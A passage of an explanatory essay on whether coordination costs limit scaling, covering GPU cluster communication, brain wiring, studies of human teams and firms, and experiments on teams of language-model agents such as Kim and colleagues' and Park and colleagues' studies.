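Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, found that messages between buildings in such a cluster took 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside one section of a building and used data parallelism between buildings. With data parallelism, groups of chips can start averaging the corrections for one layer while they are still calculating those for another, so most of the delay does not lengthen training. Only 11% of the traffic crossed between buildings.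 New communication software also shortened each training step by up to 12%.

A network delay that barely affects a small cluster can seriously slow a large one. Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, recorded training runs of xAI's Grok-1 model and calculated how longer delays would affect them. Raising the delay between servers from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond would slow a run on 16 chips by less than 0.3%. On 4,096 chips, it would lengthen a training step from about 11 seconds to 31, because about 22,500 messages have to travel one after another. Delays of up to about 50 microseconds, the range found in today's data centres, would have a negligible effect.

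The model by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leaves out hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. When all the chips work in step, a single failure can stop the whole cluster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) simulates such failures and compares one synchronised cluster with 16 groups that train separately and exchange parameters in the background.

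| Chips | Useful time, one group | Equivalent working chips | Useful time, 16 groups | Equivalent working chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 132,000 | 99% | 149,000 |
| 600,000 | 69% | 414,000 | 96% | 576,000 |
| 2,400,000 | 40% | 960,000 | 86% | 2,064,000 |

As chips are added to a single group, the share of their work that is useful falls steeply, but total useful work keeps rising. Dividing the cluster into groups recovers most of the loss. The failures and the millions of chips were simulated, while the real experiments used thousands of chips.

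Groups that rarely exchange data can also be far apart. *Agora* (2026) describes how a company trained a model with 8 billion parameters on different kinds of chips in different places, at about 63% of the efficiency of a single cluster. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a much larger training run, using 10 gigawatts across 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre, is technically feasible. Light travels that length of fibre in about 24 milliseconds, which is short compared with a training step of several seconds.

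### Slower training or a worse model

Waiting for data makes training slower and more expensive, but it doesn't change the scaling law for loss. If the chips synchronise after every update, they make almost exactly the same changes to the parameters as one enormous chip would.

With a fixed deadline, time that chips spend waiting reduces the amount of training. In the experiment by Fernandez and colleagues, sixteen times as many chips did ten times as much work. Under Chinchilla's published constants, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and sixteen times would have cut it by 35%. The waiting reduces the improvement by five percentage points, but the larger cluster still produces the better model.

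Some ways of reducing communication change what the model learns. In DiLoCo, a method from Google, each group of chips trains its own copy for many updates before the groups combine their changes. Although the copies drift apart in the meantime, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo often gave a lower loss than ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text, with over 100 times less communication. Li and colleagues, however, considered only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, so that model developers would not have to deal with side effects.

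### Wiring in brains

Brains have a similar communication problem, and their wiring takes up much of their space. Grey matter contains the bodies of neurons and their short connections. White matter consists mostly of axons, the long fibres that link distant regions. In 2000 the neuroscientists Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 species of mammal and found that white matter volume grows roughly as grey matter volume to the power of 1.23. A brain with ten times the grey matter therefore has about 17 times the white matter.

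In larger brains, each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others, because the number of connections per neuron does not rise in proportion to the number of neurons. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. If each one had 10,000 connections, all to different neurons, it would reach fewer than one in a million of the others. Most connections are short, and neighbouring neurons do much of their work without involving distant regions.

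Long connections take up even more space if signals must cross a larger brain without added delay. In axons with an insulating sheath, speed is roughly proportional to thickness. If a brain doubles in length, width and height, and its long-distance signals must arrive as quickly as before, each long axon has to be twice as long and twice as thick, so it takes up eight times the volume. The brain has also grown eightfold, so the same share of its volume holds only as many of these axons as before, even if it has eight times as many neurons. The larger brain must therefore have longer signal delays, fewer long connections per neuron or a larger share of white matter.

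This supports the claim that the resources needed for communication grow faster than the number of parts, but it doesn't show that a larger brain would be less intelligent. Brain size is also limited because brains use a lot of energy and large heads make birth dangerous. We therefore can't tell from the size of the human brain how large a brain could get before its wiring stopped it from improving.

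Signals can also travel much faster in computers than in brains. At 10 metres per second, a plausible speed for a long axon in the cortex, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 cm of brain. A signal in optical fibre travels 3,000 km in that time. A computer with the same delays as a brain could therefore be as wide as a continent, but chips also work much faster than neurons, so they could do more computation during the same delay.

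Many recent language models also save computation by being sparse. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to only one or a few of them. With 64 experts and one in use per token, a layer can hold 64 times as many parameters as a layer with a single block, for the same amount of arithmetic. The similarity to brains is loose, because the router chooses again for every token and any expert may be needed next.

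Sparsity reduces arithmetic more than it reduces communication. Each token has to travel to the chip that holds its expert, and each expert receives only a small part of the batch, which makes its calculations less efficient. Li and colleagues found that more experts also mean more data to synchronise between buildings. In simulations by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, H100 clusters stayed well utilised up to 7 × 10^28 operations with sparse models and 2 × 10^28 with dense ones, so sparsity raised the limit by less than a factor of four.

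### A faster mind that has to wait

A system can also become faster without new parts. Signal delay limits this, because a faster system has less time for each message. Signals travel about 20 million times as fast in optical fibre as in an axon that conducts at 10 metres per second. A system running 1,000 times as fast as a brain could therefore be 20,000 times as wide, or about 3 km across, before delays took up the same share of its time as they do in a brain.

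The outside world would not speed up along with a faster thinker. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 60 of thinking and writing, 30 of waiting for experiments and 10 of waiting for replies from other people. If the researcher thinks ten times as fast, the project takes 6 + 30 + 10 = 46 days, a speed-up of about 2.2. If the researcher thinks a thousand times as fast, the 10 days of waiting for replies would feel like 27 years, and the project would still take just over 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5.

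Gustafson's reply applies here too. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast needs 6 days of thinking per project instead of 60, and can work on other projects while waiting. With enough projects, laboratories and colleagues, the researcher could finish ten times as many projects in a year, although each would still take at least 46 days. The gain is large for someone with many separate questions but small for someone who urgently needs the answer to one.

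The amount of waiting isn't always fixed either. The faster researcher might do twice as much thinking, which takes 12 days, and use it to design experiments that take 15 days instead of 30. The project would then take 12 + 15 + 10 = 37 days, less than the 40 that Amdahl's law seemed to require. How much waiting extra thought can save depends on the subject. A researcher can replace some experiments with calculations, but can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

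## What human organisations show, and whether it applies to AI

People who expect coordination problems to limit large AI systems are usually thinking of companies rather than chips or neurons. Researchers have studied groups of people for over a century, and some studies separate the effect of coordination problems from other reasons large groups underperform.

### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system of the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), he gave two reasons why adding programmers can delay a project. Experienced members have to train the newcomers, which takes time in proportion to the number who join. If each of the n parts of the work must be coordinated separately with every other part, communication grows faster, as n(n−1)/2.

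In his example, three programmers have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate was right, 9 person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them. The other two do 2 person-months of work, which leaves 7 for a team of five to do in the final month.

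Five people need 1.4 months for that, so the project would take 4.4 months in total. Without the newcomers it would have taken 5, so training alone doesn't make it later. But the manager also has to divide the work again, which wastes some finished work and makes testing longer. Brooks concluded that the project would finish just as late as if nobody had joined. He gave no figure for the extra work, but it would have to come to 3 person-months for his conclusion to be true.

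The example also shows why the law is about late projects. On these figures, it takes three months for the newcomers to make up for the work lost by adding them, so they would delay a project with two months of work left but speed up one with a year left. Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification. O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, from a later edition of the book, gives an estimate by Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can add 30% to its staff each year. At that rate, its staff could double in under three years.

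### Pulling on a rope

The French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people could pull a load, alone and in groups. Later psychologists knew his results only from a short German summary until *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described the original article, which used data from the 1880s. The table uses the figures from *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979). The loss is the difference between what the group pulled and what its members would have pulled separately.

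| People | Total pull | Share of potential | Loss | Pairs of people | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 kg | 100% | 0 kg | 0 | |
| 2 | 117 kg | 93% | 9 kg | 1 | 9 kg |
| 3 | 160 kg | 85% | 29 kg | 3 | 10 kg |
| 8 | 248 kg | 49% | 256 kg | 28 | 9 kg |

The psychologist Ivan Steiner noticed that the loss is proportional to the number of pairs of people in the group, as we would expect if it came from the growing number of links between them. If the pattern continued, the eighth person would add nothing and a group of 15 couldn't move the rope.

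*The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974), a careful replication with 17 groups of six male students, did not find this pattern. Pairs pulled at 91% of their potential, groups of three at 82% and groups of six at 78%. A constant loss per pair would have reduced the groups of six to about 55%.

The team then separated lost coordination from lost effort. They blindfolded 36 students and had assistants stand behind each one and pretend to pull. Students who believed that five others were helping pulled at 86% of their solo strength. Since nobody else was pulling, the 14% loss must have come from reduced effort. That is about two thirds of the 22% lost in the real groups of six.

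Latane and colleagues ran a similar experiment with shouting. Students wore blindfolds and headphones playing loud noise, so they couldn't tell whether anyone else was shouting. Real groups of six produced 36% of their potential sound, while students who only believed they were in a group of six produced 74%. Across the experiment, Latane and colleagues attributed half the loss to reduced effort and half to poor coordination, which included sound waves cancelling each other out. They suggested that people might stop holding back if someone measured each person's contribution.

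In all of these experiments, larger groups produced more in total, but with diminishing returns. Much of the loss had nothing to do with communication.

### Scientists and programmers

Studies of research teams are more relevant to intelligence than studies of rope-pulling, because research requires ideas. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017; published in *Nature* in 2019) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They used a disruption index based on later citations. Suppose that 100 later papers cite a given paper, its references or both. If 30 cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the references, the index is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. A high score means that the paper has drawn attention away from the work it built on.

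Papers by larger teams received slightly more citations but were less disruptive. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the 5% most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. About two thirds of the effect of team size on disruption remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for subject.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the index caused most of this result. Larger teams cite more references, and the longer a paper's reference list, the more likely it is that later work citing the paper also cites at least one of its references, which lowers the score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of all sizes had lists of similar length, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They got the same result with a new index that compares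 a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defended the original finding within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They show that the new index gives positive scores to 106 of the 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index classes as developing earlier work. One paper they discuss reports the creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, in sodium soon after another group had made one in rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. The old score seems more sensible because the paper extended a recent discovery. Lin and colleagues also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were still more likely than solo authors to write strongly developmental ones.

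The dispute is unresolved, but neither answer would show that adding people makes research worse. The work in the sodium paper won a Nobel Prize, even though it scores as developmental on the old index. Neither index measures output per person, which is the measure required for an argument about returns.

Studies of open-source software come closer to measuring that, but they disagree. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) covered 164 projects and found that output scaled with the number of active developers to the power of 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplied output by about 2.5. Ingo Scholtes and colleagues (2016) studied 58 projects and found that output per person fell as teams grew. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that the amount of code changed per team member scaled with team size to the power of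 −0.86. At that rate, doubling the team raises total output by only about 10%.

Most of the projects in the first study had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes's team had chosen only larger ones. Maillart and Sornette thought this could explain the conflict, since the gains in their data disappeared once projects reached 30 to 50 active developers. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, repeated both analyses and found that the choice of projects explained part of the conflict, but the methods explained more. The first team had averaged only the periods in which the relationship was statistically strong, which removed results near zero. In the second study, the first few days of a project strongly affected the result.

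Later studies summarised by Gut and Goldman found increasing returns in teams of fewer than 20, and one found that the decline began at about ten members. Productivity was also higher when a few developers did most of the work, and lower when people often had to edit code someone else had written, which supports the coordination explanation. But Sornette and colleagues also offer an explanation for increasing returns that doesn't involve cooperation, which is that a few programmers contribute far more than the rest and a larger group is more likely to include one of them.

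### Firms and cities

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because finding suppliers and agreeing on contracts costs money, so it is often cheaper to employ someone permanently than to buy their services each time. In his account, a company stops growing when organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside. This limit depends on the outside price, so a company can stop growing even if one more employee would still raise its output.

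In 1967 Oliver Williamson described one reason internal costs rise. Managers can supervise only a few people each, so a larger company needs more levels, and each level loses or distorts some of what passes through. If 90% of the chief executive's intentions survive each level, 81% survive two and 53% survive six. Williamson later asked why a large company can't avoid this by leaving its divisions alone except when interference would help. Part of his answer was that top managers can't credibly promise to interfere only then, which weakens the divisions' incentives.

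Larger cities produce more per person. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found that wages, economic output and patents in cities grow roughly as population to the power of 1.15. A city with twice the population therefore produces about 2.2 times as much, or 11% more per person. West's 2017 book *Scale* reports a power of about 0.9 for companies, so a company with twice the staff sells about 7% less per employee. Size may not be the cause of cities' higher output, because ambitious people move to large cities, but output per person clearly doesn't have to fall when millions of people live close together.

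The contrast is probably because nobody has to fit a city's activities into one plan. A restaurant and a software company can share the same roads, customers and pool of workers without communicating, while two departments working on the same product have far more to agree on.

### How structure changes the sign

Companies can copy some of this independence. On OS/360, every programmer received the project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas recommended instead that programmers see only how to use one another's modules, not what was inside them. Brooks dismissed this in 1975 as a "recipe for disaster", but in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995) he admitted that Parnas had been right.

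The earlier toy model, in which each person does 100 units of work and each link uses up 1 unit, shows how much this can matter. In the divided version, people work in teams of ten, and one contact from each team keeps in touch with the contacts from all the other teams.

| People | Links if all connect | Work left | Links in teams of ten | Work left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 | 495 | 9,505 |
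| 200 | 19,900 | 100 | 1,090 | 18,910 |

Doubling the staff destroys nearly all the useful output in one structure and almost doubles it in the other, even though the people and the effort per link are the same. Whether adding people raises or lowers output therefore depends on the organisation's structure as well as its size. The divided version assumes that the teams' work rarely overlaps. If the manager divides the job badly, people won't learn about problems that involve more than one team until they try to combine the pieces. Brooks accepted that hiding details can cause such errors, but thought it made software easier to change.

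### What changes when the workers are copies

Several writers have argued that AI systems would avoid most of the costs of human organisations. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that people can't merge their brains and must communicate through narrow channels such as speech, whereas an AI might put extra hardware into one larger mind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "collective superintelligence", a large group of minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. He expects it to do best on problems that divide easily into parts, and argues that copies of one program could share goals and memories. In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company that copies its best workers and their knowledge, and runs enough copies of its chief executive to oversee everything.

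These are arguments about what could happen, and they are more convincing for some causes of human inefficiency than for others.

The clearest difference between people and AI models is the speed of communication. At 300 words a page, the OS/360 workbook would have held about 3 million words, or roughly 4 million tokens. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 200 hours to read it, while a model that takes in 10,000 tokens a second would need about seven minutes. But the workbook is four times too long for a context window (the text a model can consider at once) of a million tokens, so the model would have to read it in pieces and rely on notes.

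Faster reading also reduces the time each link takes, but not the number of links. Suppose each copy writes a report of 1,000 tokens and reads everyone else's. With 100 copies, each has to read 99,000 tokens. With 10,000 copies, each has to read about 10 million, which no longer fits in the context window. Copies could therefore work in larger groups than people can while still reading everyone's reports, but past some size they too would need summaries or separate teams.

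Training time mostly disappears when the new workers are copies of an AI. A new copy has all the general skills of the original, and if it starts with the same context, it also knows as much about the project. In Brooks's example, two new copies could start work immediately, and the five workers would finish the remaining 9 person-months of work in 1.8 months, on schedule. Even if dividing the work again still took 3 person-months, the project would finish after 4.4 months instead of 5, so Brooks's law would not hold for copies in this example. The copies would need hardware, including separate memory for each one's context.

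Conflicting motives should matter less among AI copies, though this is less certain. Copies don't get tired, compete for promotion or save their strength for tasks where they are measured individually, so the effort lost in the rope experiments may have no equivalent. But copies with the same parameters can still have different goals. If each tries to get the best score on its own part of a job, they can work against one another much as departments do. Full agreement also has a drawback, since colleagues with different interests often expose one another's mistakes.

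Human organisations also lose knowledge when people leave or projects move. According to O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, Fernando Corbató of MIT advised long projects to expect a fifth of their staff to leave each year, so that only a third of the original team would remain after five years. Brooks had seen about half a dozen attempts to move a project to another laboratory, and each time the new team in effect started again, even with good documents and some of the old staff. A company can store a model's parameters indefinitely, but what a copy learns in its context during a job is lost unless someone saves it. A developer can also train the model on records of what the copies learned and send the update to all of them. It is less clear how well this works for specialists, because training on one task can make a model worse at others, and copies trained for different tasks are no longer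 identical.

Managers' limited attention is only partly a human problem. An AI manager can forward a message word for word, so it may lose much less at each level than Williamson's managers did. If each level preserved 99% of the intentions instead of 90%, then 94% would survive six levels. A company could also run a thousand copies of the manager and have each one read different reports. But if a decision depends on all the reports, either one copy has to make it from what fits in its context, or the copies have to exchange summaries and reach agreement, which is another coordination problem.

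Copies of an AI may duplicate more work than people do. If a problem has 100 possible approaches and 100 people each pick one at random, they will try about 63 of them. If 100 identical copies each have a 90% chance of picking the same favourite and otherwise choose at random, they will try only about 10. The owner can easily prevent this by assigning a different approach to each copy, but only if someone has thought of all the approaches. One explanation for increasing returns is that larger groups are more likely to include an exceptional programmer. This doesn't apply to identical copies, because adding more of them doesn't make an exceptional one more likely.

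Copies share mistakes for the same reason. In a human team, a second reader may know something the first doesn't, but a second copy has the same gaps in its knowledge, so it may approve the first copy's error. In the test on Colombian law described earlier, even different models tended to choose the same wrong answers. Fresh context, different instructions or a reliable checker can help, but more copies don't add new knowledge.

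### Whether AI should be organised like a society

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) treats organisation as the source of intelligence, whereas most critics of scaling treat it as a cost. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, came from new ways of connecting minds. They imagine AI agents that copy themselves for a difficult task, give each copy a part and recombine the results, with "intelligence growing like a city". They also note that AI researchers have hardly used what social scientists know about team size and hierarchy. James Evans also co-wrote the study that found small research teams more disruptive than large ones.

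Evans and colleagues' main evidence from AI is that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write debates between different points of view within a single chain of reasoning, and that encouraging this makes them more accurate. This is evidence that disagreement is useful, but it is little evidence about large groups, because the debate takes place in one context, with no messages to send and no separate workers to coordinate. Evans and colleagues also reject the idea of building one enormous mind, but the scaling laws give no reason to choose between a larger model and an organised group, since a developer can train a larger model and then organise copies of it.

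*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (Holme, 2026), a blog post by the network scientist Petter Holme, replies that groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity. Holme cites the falling returns to academic research as evidence that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. He suggests that collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now roughly cancel out, in which case AI agents trained on human knowledge might not get much further than people have. Falling returns in science are weak evidence for this, because they could also come from problems getting harder, which would slow even a perfectly organised group.

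Holme doesn't claim to know which account is right, and he recommends that people stop drawing arguments from human society altogether, though he admits he had just done so himself. That goes too far for costs that come from the work itself, such as steps that have to wait for one another or pieces that have to fit together, since these affect any group of workers. But he is right about size, because the point at which a human team stops gaining from more members can't be used to predict where a team of AI agents would stop. Copies save most of the training time and may save the lost effort, but they are more likely than people to repeat each other's work and mistakes.

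## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can directly measure the size at which adding AI agents to a team stops improving its results. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most of the experiments involve fewer than ten agents, although OpenAI has used about 10,000 on a single problem.

### Four ways to organise a team

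Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents. Each works alone on the task, and a final step joins their answers together without checking them or taking a vote.
- A central coordinator. One agent divides the job, hands out the parts, checks the results and combines them.
- Peer discussion. Every agent exchanges messages with every other agent over several rounds until they agree.
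- A hybrid. A coordinator runs the team, but the agents can also send messages to one another.

All five arrangements had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget, so each member of a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

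Teams needed more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) than a single agent to finish a task. A single agent took about 7 turns on average, a team of independent agents 11, a team whose agents discussed the task with each other 26, a team with a coordinator 28, and a team with both discussion and a coordinator 44.

The budgets may not have been completely equal. Teams with a coordinator succeeded about as often as single agents overall, but had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used more tokens in total. Perhaps the limit covered reasoning but not messages.

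### Gains and losses at equal budgets

The table gives the average share of tasks completed by a single agent and by two of the four kinds of team.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Workbench (office work) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
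| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Every kind of team did much better than a single agent on financial analysis and much worse on PlanCraft. Peer discussion brought small gains in web research (35%) and office work (66%). Across all six sets, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

Records of the agents' work show why the two extremes differ. In a financial task, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. To make a wall in PlanCraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object. The coordinator had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and reporting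 on them used part of the budget.

The experiment used a fixed compute budget, so it shows whether a team or a single agent makes better use of the same compute. These losses therefore aren't negative returns to compute. Adding agents usually adds compute too, and the PlanCraft result doesn't show whether the larger total would help.

Kim and colleagues also tried teams of up to nine agents with two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its peak in peer discussion with fewer. They fitted a formula to the number of turns:

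turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Here n is the number of agents. Doubling the team from five agents to ten triples the number of turns, while the number of possible links between agents grows roughly fourfold. The fit averages over different kinds of team, so it is only a rough guide, and extending it to a hundred agents would be guesswork.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. The researchers derived these figures from the tokens in the records, as estimates of the extra work caused by failures between agents. The figures can't be ratios of failed tasks, because a single agent already failed about half of its tasks. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

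Checking reduced some kinds of mistake. In 16% to 25% of cases, single agents left out information they had already found, and a coordinator lowered this to 8%. But hybrid teams misread messages or clashed over who should do what in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for teams with a coordinator and 3% for teams that used peer discussion.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Once one agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks in a set, adding others seldom raises the score, because there is less room for improvement and coordination still adds overhead.

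On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases. But each score came from only 20 tasks, so it could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The six sets of tasks also differ in ways other than difficulty. On PlanCraft, single agents did well and teams did badly, which fits the rule, but the short chains of dependent steps in its tasks explain the result at least as well.

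The study's conclusions have become more modest since its first version in December 2025. That version covered 180 combinations and four sets of tasks, and its formula for predicting a team's score explained just over half of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. With six sets of tasks, the formula explained only 37%, or 41% with a better measure of each model's ability. Most of its terms were also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for similarities among results from the same set of tasks. The 2026 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, presents the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

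The formula is still useful for choosing a structure. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the combinations that the researchers had held back, although these came from the same six sets of tasks. It is much worse at predicting actual scores on a new kind of task.

### What happens with more compute per agent

The tasks in that study were short, averaging only 4,800 tokens of reasoning. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave their agents far more tokens, with each team member getting as many as an agent working alone.

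The teams had no coordinator and no fixed roles. Each agent claimed an approach that no other agent had taken and posted its results, failures and code in a shared folder. Under their instructions, agents were to adopt another agent's approach only if it had produced a clearly better result, and even then to keep at least one variation of their own.

The first test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The next table compares teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with the same number of agents playing separately. A game counts as solved if any agent solves it.

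| Agents | Solved separately | Solved as a team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The last column overstates the saving because agents in teams used more tokens each. Measured in tokens, matching the team took 3.8 times the compute for three agents and 4.9 times for five.

On a game called LP85, none of 64 attempts by single agents succeeded, but teams of five agents solved it 65% of the time. Park and colleagues also gave one agent five times the usual number of moves, and it still fell far short of the team. Communication made this harder problem solvable, while more attempts or a longer attempt did not.

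Communication was a disadvantage when compute was scarce. Agents working separately did better than communicating agents until each had produced about 400,000 tokens, a delay that Park and colleagues call a coordination tax. When five agents had to share one agent's budget of moves, they did worse than one agent working alone, even on LP85. This disadvantage may partly explain why the results differ from those of Kim and colleagues, whose teams had to share about 4,800 tokens.

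A packing puzzle shows how the teams outperformed single agents. The agents had to write a program that fits irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible. In the best run, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow to bring much improvement. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message and made it fast enough to use. A third then changed the method to count contact with the rectangle's sides as well. The team of three reached a score of 0.945 in three hours, while the best of 60 single agents reached 0.883 and the best published score was 0.894.

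On a longer job, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours trying to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes. The best program from four agents working separately was 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution known to Park and colleagues was 2,461. As in the games, the team was behind at first, for about an hour.

All three jobs gave the agents a reliable measure of progress, so they could tell which of the other agents' ideas were worth copying. Terminal-Bench 2.0 often gives no such measure, and a team of two agents did no better on it than two separate attempts. Earlier experiments in which agents only exchanged opinions often found no benefit either, and Park and colleagues suggest that this was also because the agents lacked a reliable measure. Without a way to check, an agent may give up a good solution for another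 agent's worse one.

The gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from only four of the 25 games, and no team had more than five members. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on these games, so building a better model has helped much more on this test than running five copies of a weaker one as a team.

### When larger groups split

Adding agents can make a group less accurate even when each one brings new information. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment by NTT Research, a laboratory owned by the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. Each agent saw a small part of a hidden flag, and the group discussed which country it belonged to. Accuracy rose from 4 agents to 16, levelled off at 32 and declined at 64 and 128.

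A larger group saw more of the flag, but it also had more members whose part matched the wrong country's flag. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right answer, while 64 split into two camps that each kept reinforcing their own view. The return from adding agents was negative here because of the way they combined what they knew.

The design of the group strongly affected the result. In one version, a manager read all the observers' reports and made the decision. This version gave the best result in the study when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the manager and the older GPT-4o served as the observers, but it did much worse when GPT-4o was the manager. Shaw therefore treats the peak at 16 as specific to this task, these models and this way of communicating.

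### Identical and varied agents

The gains from adding copies of one model level off early because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that two agents that differ from each other can match or beat 16 identical ones. The agents can differ in their models, instructions or tools.

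The earlier formula for voters who share mistakes shows how this is possible. If the correlation between any two votes is 0.47, 16 copies count as two independent voters. A million copies would count as only 2.1, so copies beyond the sixteenth add almost nothing. In the ICLR paper's terms, performance depends on how many distinct channels of information a team has, and another copy rarely adds one.

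Variety helps less if it means adding weaker models. In Kim and colleagues' web research experiments, teams that mixed strong and weak models under a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model. In peer discussion, mixing added just 2 points. In NTT's experiment, by contrast, groups of eight that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than groups of either alone. Shaw attributes this to GPT-4o holding more firmly to what it had seen while GPT-5.4 considered more alternatives.

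A team can get some variety without using different models. Park and colleagues used identical agents in their experiments but required each to start with a different approach. In the digit-recognition task, one agent's approach fell behind the best result, but the agent later combined it with another agent's design, which helped produce the final program.

### Teams doing real work

Companies also use teams of agents for practical work outside experiments. Anthropic's research system, released in 2025, has a lead agent that plans a search and several helpers that look for information at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test.

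The system also used far more compute. Anthropic estimated that a single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a related web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens rather than from teamwork.

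Early versions of the system coordinated badly. The lead agent sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question, and helpers distracted one another with constant updates. When the lead agent gave vague instructions, several helpers ran the same search. Anthropic fixed much of this by telling the lead agent how to divide work and how many helpers to use for each question.

In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux operating system. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

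Carlini's 16 agents had no coordinator. Each agent claimed a task by putting a file in a shared folder, which worked well while there were many failing tests to choose from. But compiling Linux was a single large task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, and 15 of them added almost nothing. Carlini solved the problem by using an existing compiler for most of the Linux files and the new one for a random selection, so that different agents hit different bugs. This divided the job, so more of the agents were useful.

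Teams may also find more just because they look in more places. Park and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Anthropic in which coordinating agents found more security flaws than agents working separately, but used more tokens and searched more widely. In the areas that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

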